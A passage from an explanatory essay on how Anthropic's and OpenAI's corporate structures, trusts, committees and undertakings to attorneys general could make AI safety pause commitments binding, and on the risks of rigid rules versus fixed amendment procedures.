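|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 per cent of general votes in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes |
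| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

Under this structure, public investors can't outvote the founders, whether to end a pause or to keep one in place. Shareholders don't vote on the policy anyway. If Anthropic put a pause rule in its charter and a simple majority could change it, the founders' votes alone would decide. If changing it required a two-thirds vote, the founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the public's votes.

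The founders alone have less power over the trust, but Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that they could overrule it together with the employees. Many employees own shares and would bear part of the cost of a pause, but they may have joined Anthropic because of its safety promises, so it's hard to predict which side they would take.

The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in its holding company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's relative power should grow as the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. Staggered terms slow down new investors trying to take over a board, but they could also protect directors who had weakened a safety policy.

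Listing also makes it easier to sue over the balancing duty. In a private public benefit corporation, only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported, this would be $30 billion of stock. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough.

People who own no shares still can't bring this claim. Courts also defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment could have approved it. A board that dropped a pause and gave a reasoned case for continuing would probably meet that standard.

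### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its foundation still controls the business. When the business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the change protected the nonprofit's charitable purpose. It made several commitments to them about governance and safety, and in return they agreed not to oppose the change.

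Only the foundation can appoint the directors of the business, and it can also remove them. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not the shareholders' financial interests. In the worked example, this should remove much of the 10 from the directors' calculation. They could still argue that falling behind a careless rival would harm the mission, much as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pause.

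The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the business develops and releases models. It can require additional safeguards or halt a release, even if the model's risk is below the threshold at which OpenAI's policy would halt the release. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board, not the business's, but may attend the business's board meetings as an observer.

None of these undertakings names a future model, but the committee's authority covers OpenAI's models and AI systems in general. It therefore applied to GPT-6 Astra, released almost a year later, and will apply to Astra's successors. California's agreement also refers to risks from artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI had not said it had built.

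The undertakings preserve the committee's power to stop a model but set no conditions under which it must use that power. OpenAI could delete a pause rule from its Preparedness Framework without the attorneys general's consent. The committee could then halt the next model anyway, or let it proceed without breaking any undertaking. OpenAI also agreed to give notice of significant changes to its corporate governance, but a new capability threshold would not obviously count as one.

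These arrangements are harder to undo than an ordinary company policy. An attorney general who supervises charities can go to court without being an OpenAI customer or having lost money. But the attorney general has to learn about a problem and want to act on it, and a successor may have other priorities.

Legal control can fail in practice, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but using it could have left the company they controlled with almost no staff. A committee that halted an important model might face similar pressure.

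Overseers also depend on the company for information. Fortune (2026) reported that former board members testified in the Musk case that Altman had misled them. The committee chair's access to board meetings should help. Fortune also reported that Fried does not think the 2025 restructuring resolved the underlying conflict between investors and the people who guard the mission.

### When a binding rule is the wrong rule

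A company that makes its promises hard to undo may be unable to correct a mistaken one. Anthropic's 2023 policy required ASL-3 protections for any model that could replicate itself autonomously. A year later, Anthropic concluded that the level of this ability it had first considered did not require those protections. If the rule had been in the charter, the company might have had to pause a model for lacking protections it no longer thought necessary.

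The 2023 policy also called for a safety margin in testing, so that a model would stay below a dangerous threshold even with six times the effective compute. Anthropic later found the science of testing too immature to support such a precise figure. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

A fixed rule can be too weak as well as too strict. OpenAI's original 2023 threshold for critical cyber abilities was much harder to reach than the revised one. If the attorneys general had insisted on keeping it, Astra might not have counted as critical, in which case OpenAI would not have had to apply the strongest safeguards.

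Binding rules can also encourage a company to weaken its safety tests. Suppose the company in the worked example posts a bond of 7, so that openly breaking its promise costs 11 and pausing costs 10. If it could instead run a weak test and conclude that the model isn't dangerous, with the risk of discovery making this cost only 5, it would do that. Without the bond, it would have broken its promise openly at a cost of 4, and the public would at least have known about the danger. Karnofsky worried about a milder form of this pressure, in which honest staff lean towards the convenient answer.

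A penalty for breaking the promise therefore works only if the company would lose more from biased testing than from a pause. Independent testers with good access to the model can increase that loss. Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest among outside reviewers help, but the reviewers mainly assess a report the company wrote, and Anthropic can release a model before they comment.

### Fixing the procedure and leaving the content open

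A company could avoid some of these problems by binding itself only to a procedure for changing its policy. It could still revise any threshold, but only after giving 90 days' notice, listing every weakened commitment and getting an outside body's consent. Models already in training would stay under the old rules. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic could still have corrected its rule on autonomous replication within a few months, but it could not have weakened a rule on the day it released the model that the rule would have stopped. The company would still face pressure to bias tests of models already in training, but that pressure should be weaker for later models because it would have an honest way to change a bad rule.

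Anthropic's record gives some support for making procedures hard to change. Williams and Freund note that the first version of its policy included both the promise to pause and procedural commitments, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Every revision has kept the officer's position, but the promise to pause was dropped. This may only mean that procedures are easier to keep, but a notice period would also be much easier to keep than an indefinite pause.

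If the procedure for amending the safety policy appears only in the policy itself, the board can delete the notice period one day and the pause the next. To prevent this, the company would have to put the procedure in its charter and require the outside body's consent to change it. Anthropic's charter already has similar provisions. According to loops, the trust's special share can't become ordinary shares without the trust's consent, and Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Anthropic could add changes to its safety policy to the actions that require notice.

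Even a good procedure would sometimes be too slow, so if a threshold turned out to be plainly wrong, the outside body could waive the notice period and publish its reasons. Companies would probably ask for a waiver whenever a rival released a strong model, so the body's members would need enough technical knowledge to judge the request and enough independence to refuse it.
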